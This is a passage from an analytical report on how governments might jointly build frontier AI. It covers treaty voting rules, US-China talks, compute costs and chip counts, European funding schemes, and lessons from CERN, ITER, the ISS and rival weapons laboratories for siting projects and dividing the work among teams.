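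The founders' consent is then the only rule that restrains the United States. It lets any four founders block a major decision, however small their stakes. But the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. This may be an oversight, since Forethought describes the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. If governments signed the draft as written, the United States could decide alone which values the AI should have, which countries could join, and how to amend the treaty.

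Intelsat's negotiators avoided this problem by requiring 12.5 points on top of the American votes. The extra votes always had to come from other members, so no change in those members' shares could get around the rule. MacAskill could fix his treaty by restoring the founders' consent or by adopting the Intelsat rule.

The draft also copies Intelsat's promise to renegotiate. Members would agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The smaller founders would probably do better to settle the permanent terms at the start, while the United States still needed their machines and money, because it might not need either five years after AGI.

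The United States would have to be persuaded that even this much sharing was worthwhile. MacAskill's reasons include shared costs, first claim on scarce chips, and the possibility that foreign researchers would be reluctant to help one country dominate everyone else. He thinks American leaders are more likely to agree if they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so fast that methods might become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. But he thinks they probably won't expect one.

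The present administration would be a difficult partner. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the administration's preferred name for AI.) His objection does not quite fit a project with a built-in American majority, but such a project would still let four foreign governments stop an American release.

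### Mid-sized powers by themselves

A project without the United States or China would give the bridge powers their own AI developer. No member would be big enough to outvote the rest, so smaller members would have less reason to fear that their partners would take over.

Member countries could adopt CERN's rules, under which each country has one vote and pays according to its national income. CERN's council mostly agrees on budgets and machines, and it has years to do so. If an AI project's council had to decide within days whether to halt a training run, equal votes might leave nobody in charge.

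Belfield regards a project without the United States as the allies' second choice. It could combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking with British and Canadian researchers, and it would slow a purely American project by denying it both. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China, which Washington could threaten to withdraw. Belfield doubts that they could defend themselves or that Britain and France would extend their nuclear protection to Asia. The Asian members would be the most likely to refuse to join, and without them the project would lose much of its chip industry.

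The threat may still be useful in negotiations. In the 1960s the Europeans bargained with the United States as a bloc, which strengthened their position and saved the Americans time. MacAskill recommends that a small group of democracies do the same, forming a coalition before they approach Washington. He lists many threats they could make, including withholding chipmaking machines, building an "Airbus for AGI" (after the European aircraft maker that competed with Boeing) and selling model weights to China. A coalition that made the last threat would confirm American fears about sharing secrets with allies, and would probably end up with no partnership.

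Trust among the members would also be uneven. Britain, Canada and Australia are used to sharing secrets with each other and with the United States, but they have no arrangement as close with countries such as South Korea or Brazil. They might hesitate to pool sensitive work with new partners if doing so would make the United States trust them less.

### A project with both rivals

The joint American and Chinese laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose would do most to end the race, and the rest of the world would gain without having to join. But hostility between the two countries makes such a merger hard to arrange as well as valuable. Belfield calls a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of the risk of espionage. He recognises that rivals have worked together at CERN, on the International Space Station and on ITER, an experimental fusion reactor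 in France, but these are scientific projects with little military use.

MacAskill's compromise is to invite China as a minority shareholder. Even if China bought all 23 points on sale, the nine founders would still have 67% and, voting together, could carry any major decision against it. China would be giving up its own frontier training in return for a share of the profits and a vote too small to block them. A Chinese government might accept if it thought it had lost the race, but almost certainly wouldn't if it thought it could catch up.

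China seems to be trying to catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that American licences allow it to buy, because it was building its own industry. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his view that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. Bessent is not a neutral judge, but if he is right about the orders, China is giving up computing power now to avoid depending on the United States.

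The two governments have at least begun to talk. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that they had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States. At the White House that week, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) says the two governments would hold another round of the dialogue by November.

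Bessent leads the American side. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

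Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed never to launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks mentioned this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check it. Days before the summit, the American Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

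UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the next formal round was due on 27 November, with preparations running through the same trade channel. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the talks as upcoming. Abiri wanted the two sides to move on to discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect incident warnings at most and no technical cooperation, which is far short of a shared laboratory. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that even for warnings, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already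 be near the limit of what the relationship allows. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

An allied project could still share information with China without admitting it as a member. Belfield suggests that the project send rivals edited versions of its risk assessments and test results, and perhaps open itself to inspections like those in nuclear arms treaties. A project with several members has to tell them when it will start a training run and how large the run will be, and it could pass some of this on to China. China would then know that no surprise was coming, but not how to build the model. However, it would have no say in the project and might not believe what it was told.

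### When a member becomes an adversary

Founders choose members based on their relations at the time, which can change faster than a laboratory can be built. CERN worked with Russian physicists for decades, including during the Cold War. As an observer rather than a full member, Russia had no vote, but its institutes supplied equipment and staff for the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status within weeks. In June 2022 the council announced that it intended to let its agreements with Russia and Belarus expire in 2024. The Russian agreement ended on 30 November 2024, 33 months after the invasion. Around 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost their place in CERN's programme, though some kept theirs by moving to institutes in other countries. CERN also kept its separate agreement with the Joint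 Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, which is in Russia but belongs to several countries, and Ukraine objected.

CERN could take 33 months because it had no secrets to protect. In an AI project, a hostile government's citizens would have spent that time learning how to train the next model. Shutting them out on the first day would help, but they would still leave knowing the methods. The project would also lose whatever equipment and expertise the country had supplied, possibly in the middle of a training run.

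A treaty for a joint project would therefore need a quick way to suspend a member, and rules on what happens to its money, its staff and any data centres on its territory. CERN's convention lets the council expel a member that fails to meet its obligations, by a two-thirds vote of all members. MacAskill's draft makes enforcement a major decision but has no procedure for removing a founder. Under his voting rules, the other members could suspend New Zealand or Germany if the United States agreed, but they could never suspend the United States, because it would always hold more than the third of the votes needed to block the decision.

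## Finding the money, the chips and the site

A joint project that included the United States could start with the chips American companies already own. Its members would mainly have to agree on how to take over the data centres that hold those chips and what to pay the owners. The bridge powers have no comparable stock of chips, so their case is a harder test of whether a joint project could reach the frontier.

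*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) claims that the bridge powers can feasibly produce frontier models in partnership, and that without one they will lose sovereignty, security and growth. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning.

Supporters of a joint project argue that training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. Ten countries that train one model together therefore each pay a tenth of what it would cost to train it alone. Supporters consider the cheaper alternatives too risky. A foreign supplier can cut off access to a closed model, and open-weight models are between three and more than six months behind the frontier, depending on the measure. Governments may also stop companies from releasing weights once the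 models become dangerous enough.

### What the frontier would cost

Abecassis and colleagues project these costs for each year's most expensive training run and most expensive cluster (a set of chips wired together to work on one job).

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5bn | $1.1bn | $2.8bn | $6.6bn |
| Leading cluster | $3bn | $5.7bn | $10.8bn | $20.6bn |

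The 2025 figures are based on the training run for Grok 4 and the hardware behind Grok 3, both models from Elon Musk's company xAI. The later figures are projections based on past growth continuing, at 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters. A run costs less than the cluster because it uses up only part of the chips' working life.

These prices cover one training run and one cluster, and a leading company may pay for several of each in a year. The training figures exclude salaries. Epoch AI, the research group that supplied most of the data, warns that the method has significant limitations.

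Other forecasts are mostly higher. Amodei expected training runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, at least four times the projection. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* says that the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, the same $0.5 billion run would cost about $21 billion by 2028. A government that budgeted from the table could easily have only a third of the money it needed.

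CERN's annual budget of about 1.2 billion Swiss francs, or roughly $1.5 billion, would pay for one leading training run at the 2026 price but not for the cluster. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion that year. At that rate, the four companies would spend the equivalent of CERN's annual budget in about 18 hours, though much of their money goes on running models for customers.

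Abecassis and colleagues don't think the bridge powers need to match this. They want the partnership to bet on new methods and on reliability, and they cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which spent far less than the American leaders. But they describe those companies' models as "below but comparable to" the frontier, so the two examples show that a developer with a smaller budget can follow closely, not that it can lead.

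### Turning FLOP into chips and days

A project with more money can buy more chips and so finish a training run sooner. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format used for training, but in practice it spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips and performs only about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The length of a run in seconds is the total number of operations it requires, divided by the product of this lower rate and the number of chips.

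Abecassis and colleagues count 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States. Together, these would perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, or almost exactly a year.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half as much as this example. Developers publish very little about the size of their 2026 models. Epoch has found that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year. Extrapolating from that would put the largest runs of mid-2026 at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP or somewhat more, but nobody outside the companies has measured them.

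| Chips in the October 2025 count | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, estimated) | 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP (mid-2026, extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 without the United States: 79,000 | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| China: 231,000 | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| United States: 1,079,000 | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |

The times in the table are best cases, because no country would use all its chips on one training run. If the six smaller G7 members took two years to finish a run of the mid-2026 size, the leaders' runs would by then be 16 to 25 times as large, assuming the trend held.

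However, the count misses most of the world's chips. It comes from Epoch's list of known clusters, which Pilz and colleagues thought in 2025 covered only 10 to 20% of world capacity. In January 2026, Epoch used chip sales to estimate the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The three groups in the table add up to about 1.4 million, or 9% of that.

If the uncounted chips are divided among countries in the same proportions, the six smaller G7 members have about 850,000 and could finish a 10²⁷ run in five weeks. This is a rough correction, because the list may be more complete for some countries than for others. It also matters less than it seems to, because most of those chips belong to companies that need them for their own customers, and some of the companies are American. The number of chips a joint project could use depends on how many its members can buy or commandeer,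 and on whether they can put them close enough together.

The shares are also unlikely to grow without a large effort. *Compute Forecast*, which covers the period to 2031, projects that Europe is on track to host only about 3 to 5% of the world's AI computing power.

### Whether the researchers would come

Abecassis and colleagues are most optimistic about recruiting researchers. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. They hope that good salaries and a worthwhile mission will "call home" many of these researchers.

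The figure comes from Google Scholar's list of the most-cited researchers who label their field "machine learning". It includes a French scientist who has worked in California for twenty years, so it measures how many people the project could try to recruit. Citations also favour long academic careers, and a training run on 100,000 chips needs engineers who may never have published a paper. Abecassis and colleagues note that Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite having plenty of chips and data, partly because it lacked leading researchers.

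Public bodies have particular trouble hiring. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing partnership, which had only 36 staff in 2023 after missing its recruitment target. EuroHPC had chosen to keep restrictive rules on pay, conditions and nationality. The paper recommends that a joint project be legally free to pay market salaries. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* (Reddel and Pataki) adds that getting the data centres built on time probably means hiring someone who has already done it for a company.

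### What Europe has planned and what it has funded

Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations have produced the most detailed European plan. Petropoulos and colleagues put its cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Reddel and Pataki, also at the centre, calculated that competing with the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips. Each superchip contains two processors, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The 200,000 superchips would therefore match roughly a million H100s and could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in a month.

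Most of the money would have to come up front from the EU, national governments and companies. The project could later earn money by licensing its models and renting out spare computing time, but it would soon need more public money because AI chips last only about four years.

Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking as the legal form. This is a type of EU body that can take money from governments and companies and admit countries outside the EU. EuroHPC, which is a Joint Undertaking, started work ten months after the European Commission proposed it, whereas a treaty organisation like CERN would take years to set up.

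Europe has not adopted this plan. It has started several smaller schemes instead, and none of them comes close to it in size.

RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, comes closest to what the European Commission's scientific advisers had proposed. It helps scientists use AI and was never meant to build a rival to the American models. The Centre for Future Generations sees it as a way to coordinate and better fund Europe's existing researchers, and has urged the Commission to balance central facilities with work spread across many institutions.

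The Frontier AI Grand Challenge does aim at a large model. It offered one winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year to train an open model of at least 400 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, won in June 2026 (Pala, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*, 2026). If all of EuroHPC's machines together equalled 100,000 H100s, which is a generous assumption, the winner would have the equivalent of up to 2,500, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. That is about one and a half times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and a sixteenth of its estimate for Grok 4.

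The "gigafactories" are much bigger data centres that companies, universities and public bodies could use to train and run AI. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* describes the call for bids that the Commission opened on 30 July 2026. The call would support up to seven projects with as much as €10 billion of EU and national money, and the Commission hoped for at least €20 billion more from private investors. Eighteen member states signed up to buy computing time jointly.

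The EU would contribute up to €5 billion, but only €1 billion of that is for the first phase, which is probably why *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) counted only about €1 billion as committed. Bidding closed on 12 November. The next day, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the plan was not yet fully under way because member states were still fighting over competitiveness spending in the 2028–2034 EU budget.

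The size of each site depends on the most powerful of Europe's existing "AI factories", which are smaller public computing centres. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, the larger projects must eventually have at least four times as many advanced processors. If the benchmark is JUPITER, a German supercomputer with 24,000 of them, a large gigafactory would have about 96,000. With processors as fast as those in a GB200, it could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in four months if it ran nothing else.

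It would also be late. Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories by 2027. The Commission now plans to choose the winners in early 2027, sign contracts that year and have the sites running within 18 months of signature, so many may not open until 2028. The French supercomputer Alice Recoque has also been delayed, from 2026 in their memo to 2027 in EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

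The scheme closest to a joint laboratory began as the Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the European Commission planned to launch in early 2026 as the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world. The Commission's AI Office consulted more than 100 experts about it that April. The Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that they named computing infrastructure and the energy to power it as the most urgent needs for the next two years, but notes that this is not the Commission's official position.

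A similar venture, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), started in Paris on 2 December 2026. Its founders are France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg. The French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), calls it a landmark. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the founders are preparing a public consortium that will pool computing time and own a non-profit laboratory. The laboratory will hire the researchers and choose the projects. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027 and plans to study new learning methods, models of the physical world and tools for science.

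EFAI's first phase is worth more than €1 billion, including €800 million from private partners over five years, some of it in computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are also considering 100 million hours of processor time a year, which equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. If they were H100s, they would perform 1.4 × 10²⁶ useful operations in a year, so a single training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take seven years. EFAI can't train a frontier model on this budget, but it may still discover something important, because new methods often come from small experiments.

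Europe could afford to spend much more. The Centre for Future Generations' plan would cost up to €12 billion a year, less than 0.1% of the EU's economic output. But governments have so far preferred to spread smaller sums over many places and users.

Even with the money, these projects would depend on American chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that computing power in practice means American processors, and that their plan assumes continued access to them. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories. LUMI-AI, a €387.8 million supercomputer due in Finland in the second half of 2027, will use only AMD's processors, according to Hart's *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal* (2026). Buying from AMD makes Europe less dependent on Nvidia, but the US government could block exports from either company.

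### What shared purchasing did to ITER

A joint project also has to decide whether members pay in cash or in kind. The ITER fusion reactor is the best warning about paying in kind. When its seven members (the EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States) signed the agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the first experiments to begin in 2016. In 2024 the ITER Organization moved the start of research to 2034 and full fusion operation to 2039. It also announced some €5 billion in extra costs, on top of a total that outside estimates generally put at €20 billion or more.

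Nobody knows ITER's exact total cost, because the members supply roughly 90% of the project in kind. Each member has its own companies build parts of the reactor, ships them to France, and need not reveal what they cost. Governments like this arrangement because the money stays at home and their companies learn the technology. Several members wanted to learn the same technology, so ITER divided even single components among them. Europe and South Korea, for example, each make sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas, and these sections have to fit together almost perfectly.

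ITER's central organisation had to assemble the machine without controlling the factories or their budgets. A design change could affect several members' contracts, and those members all had to agree on who would pay. A late part from one country could hold up work on parts that had arrived on time. Repairs took years after engineers found that the edges of some vessel sections didn't match well enough for welding and that cooling pipes had cracked. In-kind supply made ordinary engineering problems slower and more expensive to fix, though the pandemic and the difficulty of building the first machine of its kind also caused delays.

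Chips are easier to share than reactor parts, because a project can order 100,000 identical ones from a single supplier. It loses this advantage if members contribute whatever chips they already have. JUPITER uses Nvidia processors and LUMI-AI will use AMD's, which need different software, so combining them in one training run would be difficult and slow. Similarly, Libnanews points out that the value of EFAI's 100 million hours depends on which machines the governments offer, and on whether the laboratory can get enough processors together for its largest experiments.

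Abecassis and colleagues would allow contributions in kind, and Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that countries with data centres could finance their own. ITER's history is a reason to prefer cash and a single buyer, at least for the chips used in the main training runs. Members that want work for their own companies could supply buildings, power or specialised data, where a mismatch between contributions does less harm.

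### One site or several

ITER's members also lost time choosing a site. From late 2003 until June 2005 they were split between Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan. Japan accepted the French site in return for a larger share of the jobs and contracts than its contribution would have earned, which made the division of work even more complicated. An AI project delayed by 18 months before construction began would miss at least one generation of models.

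Most proposals allow more than one site. Juijn and colleagues want one hub for the researchers and one to five for the chips. Abecassis and colleagues suggest a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states. The Commission lets bidders for gigafactories use one site, several sites in one country, or sites in different countries.

Splitting a training run across campuses is possible but awkward. Chips in one building share their results after every small step, over fast connections. Campuses hundreds of kilometres apart can't do this as quickly, so each usually trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the copies exchange updates from time to time. Abecassis and colleagues accept that chips in one place will keep some performance advantage.

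This method is also worse for security. If five campuses each train a copy, a thief could steal the complete weights from any of them, and the project needs five sets of guards and administrators. A single site is easier to protect against theft, but a fire, a sabotaged power line or a missile could stop all the work at once.

Electricity supply is a reason to spread the chips across several sites. With their servers and cooling, 79,000 H100s need about 110 megawatts. The 200,000 superchips in the Centre for Future Generations' plan would need 700 to 800 megawatts, nearly the output of a nuclear reactor. Few European grids could supply that much to a new customer within two years. Five connections of 150 megawatts would be much easier to find.

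The researchers don't have to live near the power supply. CEPS's *Sanctuaries or Cathedrals* (2025) found that the EU was building its AI factories mostly outside the leading centres of AI research, and without using Europe's most favourable energy conditions. Political fairness may have influenced the choice of sites. A separate talent hub in a city such as London or Zurich, with the chips in northern Finland, would meet the need for both talent and energy better. But someone would have to guard the permanent network connection between the researchers and the model weights.

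A host government can cut off power, refuse permits or deny visas, as well as seize the model. Spreading the project across several sites reduces this leverage only if the project can continue after losing one. If a training run needs all five sites, any of the five host governments can stop it. If the software tolerates the loss of a site, a month-long run on five equal sites would take only about a week longer on four.

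Building in several places can be faster if the sites already have power, but each needs its own permits. The Centre for Future Generations has proposed that EU countries set aside special zones with common, accelerated rules for data centres, energy and security. A project could then start with two or three campuses, each large enough to operate on its own, and expand wherever the grid had capacity.

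## Dividing the work among teams

The director of a joint project has to decide who works on what and how much each group may know about the others, whether the project has one campus or several. Several teams can work separately on the same question and check each other's results, each team can build one part of the system, or a single core team can build everything while outside teams review its work. All three arrangements have precedents in science or defence, and AI development includes tasks that suit each.

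### Two experiments that kept their results apart

CERN's Large Hadron Collider has two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, at different points on its ring. Separate collaborations, with a total of more than 6,000 physicists, built and run them, according to Scientific American's *The Last Days of the Hunt for the Higgs Boson*. Both looked for the Higgs boson, a particle theorists predicted in the 1960s to explain why other particles have mass. Two detectors cost far more than one, but no other laboratory had a machine powerful enough to repeat the measurement properly, so each experiment was the best check on the other.

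A Higgs boson breaks up almost at once, so physicists look for its debris, such as a pair of photons. Ordinary collisions produce the same debris, so to discover the boson they must find an excess of events at one mass. Physicists who have already glimpsed an excess can easily fool themselves by adjusting their rules for selecting events until it grows. By December 2011 both teams had seen hints near 125 GeV (a unit of particle mass), so they wanted to avoid this mistake with the 2012 data.

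ATLAS and CMS both worked blind. *Observation of a New Particle in the Search for the Standard Model* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2012) describes how ATLAS tuned its two sharpest searches on simulated collisions and froze them before looking at the new data. CMS agreed on its procedure before the 2012 collisions began, and its members first saw the results on 15 June. CMS also ran each of its five main searches at least twice, independently, according to CERN Courier's *Inside story* (2012).

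The ATLAS and CMS collaborations did not know each other's results. Their leaders, Fabiola Gianotti (ATLAS) and Joe Incandela (CMS), updated each other almost daily and told CERN's director-general, but nobody else knew both sets of results. Gianotti and Incandela explain in CERN's *Higgs announcement seminar on 4 July 2012* that this secrecy prevented leaks and kept the experiments from influencing each other.

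At the seminar, CMS reported an excess of 5.0 sigma at 125.5 GeV. ATLAS reported 5 sigma at around 126 GeV, which it raised to 5.9 in its published paper. Sigma measures how unlikely a result is to be a fluke. At 5 sigma, ordinary collisions alone would produce an excess this large about once in three million tries, according to Science in Public's *Observation of a New Particle with a Mass of 125 GeV* (2012). The CMS excess was slightly weaker than the 5.8 sigma its physicists expected from a Higgs boson of that mass. The CMS result alone might have left some doubt, but ATLAS had found a similar excess at nearly the same mass.

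The check was imperfect because both experiments used the same accelerator and the same theoretical predictions, and an error in either could have distorted both results.

A joint AI project could copy this arrangement when it tests a finished model. Two evaluation teams would write their tests and pass marks before they saw the model, then work separately, and only the director would see both sets of results. If one team found that the model could help someone design a pathogen and the other didn't, the director would know that at least one set of tests needed work. A second team would cost much less than a second detector, since both teams could test the same weights. But AI evaluators have no equivalent of the 5-sigma rule, because they can't calculate how a safe model would answer every question the way physicists could calculate what their data would look like without a Higgs boson.

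### Rival laboratories behind the same fence

ATLAS and CMS had to keep their secrets for only a few weeks. Two American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, have worked as a pair under permanent secrecy since 1952. Los Alamos had designed the wartime bombs and was then the country's only design laboratory. The physicist Edward Teller and others thought it was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb, and the government opened Livermore to compete with it. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) adds that a second laboratory reduced the risk of groupthink. Livermore had instructions to pursue different designs from those at Los Alamos.

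*Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Bartman, 2023) recounts that Livermore's first few designs failed when tested in 1953 and 1954, to the delight of Los Alamos. Livermore soon began to specialise in small warheads. In 1956 Teller promised a naval conference that within five years it would have a one-megaton weapon light enough for a submarine's missile and less than a tenth the size of anything comparable. The Navy deployed its first missiles with a small Livermore warhead in 1960. The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. Relations were often bitter, and a Livermore scientist joked in the 1980s that the Soviets were the competition but Los Alamos was the enemy.

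Rivals have a good reason to look for each other's mistakes. When Livermore was developing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, Los Alamos showed that the idea wouldn't work. But such reviews were fairly rare and informal before the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, because the laboratories could settle most arguments by exploding a device in Nevada. After testing stopped, they began reviewing each other's work every year. They share a supercomputer at Livermore but deliberately write separate programs to simulate explosions, because every such program has flaws, and two written independently are less likely to have the same ones.

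Developers can answer some questions about an AI model with a direct test, as the US nuclear weapons laboratories could before test explosions ended in 1992. For example, they can run the software a model writes to see whether it works. Other questions have to be answered without the decisive test, as the laboratories have had to do since. A developer can't safely give a model control of a power grid to see whether it would abuse it. When the decisive test is too dangerous to run, a project has to rely more on independent teams with different methods, so paired laboratories are probably most valuable for these questions.

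Competing laboratories also have two serious drawbacks. Each laboratory needs nearly all the secrets, so spies have two places to steal them from. The competition might also bring back, inside the project, the race that its founders wanted to end. The joke about Los Alamos suggests that there might be plenty of the enmity that makes racing dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, although two laboratories with the same owners ought to have little of it. National pride would add to the rivalry if the laboratories were in different member countries, so a director would need to reward them for finding flaws as well as for building the stronger model.

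### A module for each partner

The partners in the International Space Station divided the work by each designing and developing different parts of it. The governing agreement, which the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces, has five partners: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada, and a group of eleven European governments that act as one. NASA, the American space agency, manages the whole programme, fits the parts together and sets the overall safety requirements. A partner can usually decide alone on matters that affect only its own parts, but it has to warn the others about major design changes that might affect theirs.

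The arrangement depends on interfaces, which are agreed descriptions of everything that crosses the boundary between two parts, such as the shape of a docking port, the voltage of a power line or the format of a data signal. If both sides keep to the interface, neither needs to know how the other's module works inside. American and Soviet engineers tested extensively together before an Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soyuz in 1975. The station's partners did very few one-on-one fit checks on the ground, according to Aerospace America's *Lessons for exploration from the International Space Station*.

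Interfaces also determine what the partners learn from each other. Partners normally share the data needed for interfaces, integration and safety without restriction. If a partner has to share detailed design or manufacturing data for those purposes, it can mark the data for export control, and the recipient may then use them only for the station. Partners can transfer classified data only if both sides agree. The agreement does not require any partner to break its own laws. A country that leaves must still protect the data it received.

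American export law caused more trouble on the International Space Station than NASA expected. American contractors needed a technical assistance agreement, a form of export permission, before they could discuss certain details with foreign partners. Jacobs and See (2004), writing for NASA's Johnson Space Center in *Lessons Learned and Recommendations on International Participation from the International Space Station*, report that contractors without an agreement were repeatedly unable to share technical information. The Japanese space agency eventually accepted these agreements, but NASA and the European agency failed to settle some of theirs, and many delays followed. Jacobs and See recommend keeping technical interfaces to a minimum so that less data has to cross them.

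NASA and its partners also argued about quality. NASA often wanted more testing than the partners would pay for, and it struggled to judge whether their tests were as good as its own. They even disagreed about which tests certain off-the-shelf batteries needed. NASA had traditionally tried to control any part that could delay everything else, but it came to depend on Russia for propulsion and life support. However, partners did better work on parts they felt they owned, which is an advantage of dividing a project this way.

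Good interfaces are also hard to write. An INCOSE engineering presentation, *ISS Payload Interface Requirement Consolidation and Reduction*, describes the requirements for experiments aboard the International Space Station as "Too Many, Too Conservative". These requirements, which also covered European and Japanese interfaces, were meant to ensure that experiments would work with the station and its transport vehicles.

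An AI model is much harder to divide than a space station. Members could split up the tasks around the model, separately delivering data, tests or computing time. But seven countries can't easily train a seventh of the weights each and join them at the end, because each weight can affect the model's answers on many subjects and training changes all the weights together.

### One core team and its reviewers

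A software developer who read Bostrom's proposal for an international project thought it ignored how good software gets written. In his view, the best programmers work in small teams whose members share an office, speak a common language fluently and have known each other for years. An international effort sounded to him like the disasters in *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks's 1975 book about large software projects. He thought it would run late and over budget and, if it wasn't cancelled, might deliver something badly designed and full of bugs.

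He admitted he was no expert on the subject, and CERN is a counterexample. ATLAS and CMS both depend on software written by physicists in many countries, and it worked well enough to find the Higgs boson. But the ideas behind the CMS search date from 1990, so the collaboration had two decades to get it right. A frontier AI project that spent even two years on its first model would be well behind when it finished. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that an international team would be fast, but not to conclude that it would fail.

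The developer suggested that a core team in one place write all the software. Outside teams would follow its progress, learn to understand the code and look for flaws. A team that found a bug might take over the prestigious job of writing the AI. If the AI turned out to be very powerful but not overwhelmingly so, the world would also have several groups of experts who knew how to build one.

His inspiration was the group in Houston that wrote the space shuttle's flight software. When the journalist Charles Fishman profiled it in 1996, the group had separate teams of programmers and verifiers. The programmers tried to write code in which the verifiers would find no errors. The last 11 versions of the program, each about 420,000 lines long, had 17 errors in total.

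The shuttle group is good evidence for adversarial review, but its methods would only partly work for AI. Its verifiers could compare the program with some 40,000 pages of specifications. No one can write such specifications for a frontier model, because even its developers don't know exactly what it will be able to do. Reviewers could check the training software line by line, which is worthwhile because a bug there can ruin months of computing, but they can't check the weights that way because no programmer wrote them.

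The shuttle's verifiers were also colleagues of the programmers, whereas a joint project's reviewers might come from several governments. This may be the design's best feature for a small member, which could send five good reviewers even if it couldn't supply fifty engineers. Those reviewers would be better placed than any diplomat to notice if the host was hiding something. But anyone who understands the software well enough to find its subtle flaws can probably rebuild much of it elsewhere. A project that chose a small core team for security would lose much of that security if it explained everything to ten teams of reviewers.

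### Which parts of AI work come apart

No group of governments has ever divided the work of building a frontier model, so any plan to do so involves guesswork. The main consideration is how often people doing different jobs have to change their plans because of each other.

Developers first gather and clean a huge collection of text, images and other data. In *pre-training*, which usually uses most of the computing power, the model learns to predict what comes next in these data. Later training uses examples and tasks with scored answers to teach it to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators test what the model can do, and safety researchers study why it behaves as it does and how to make it more reliable.

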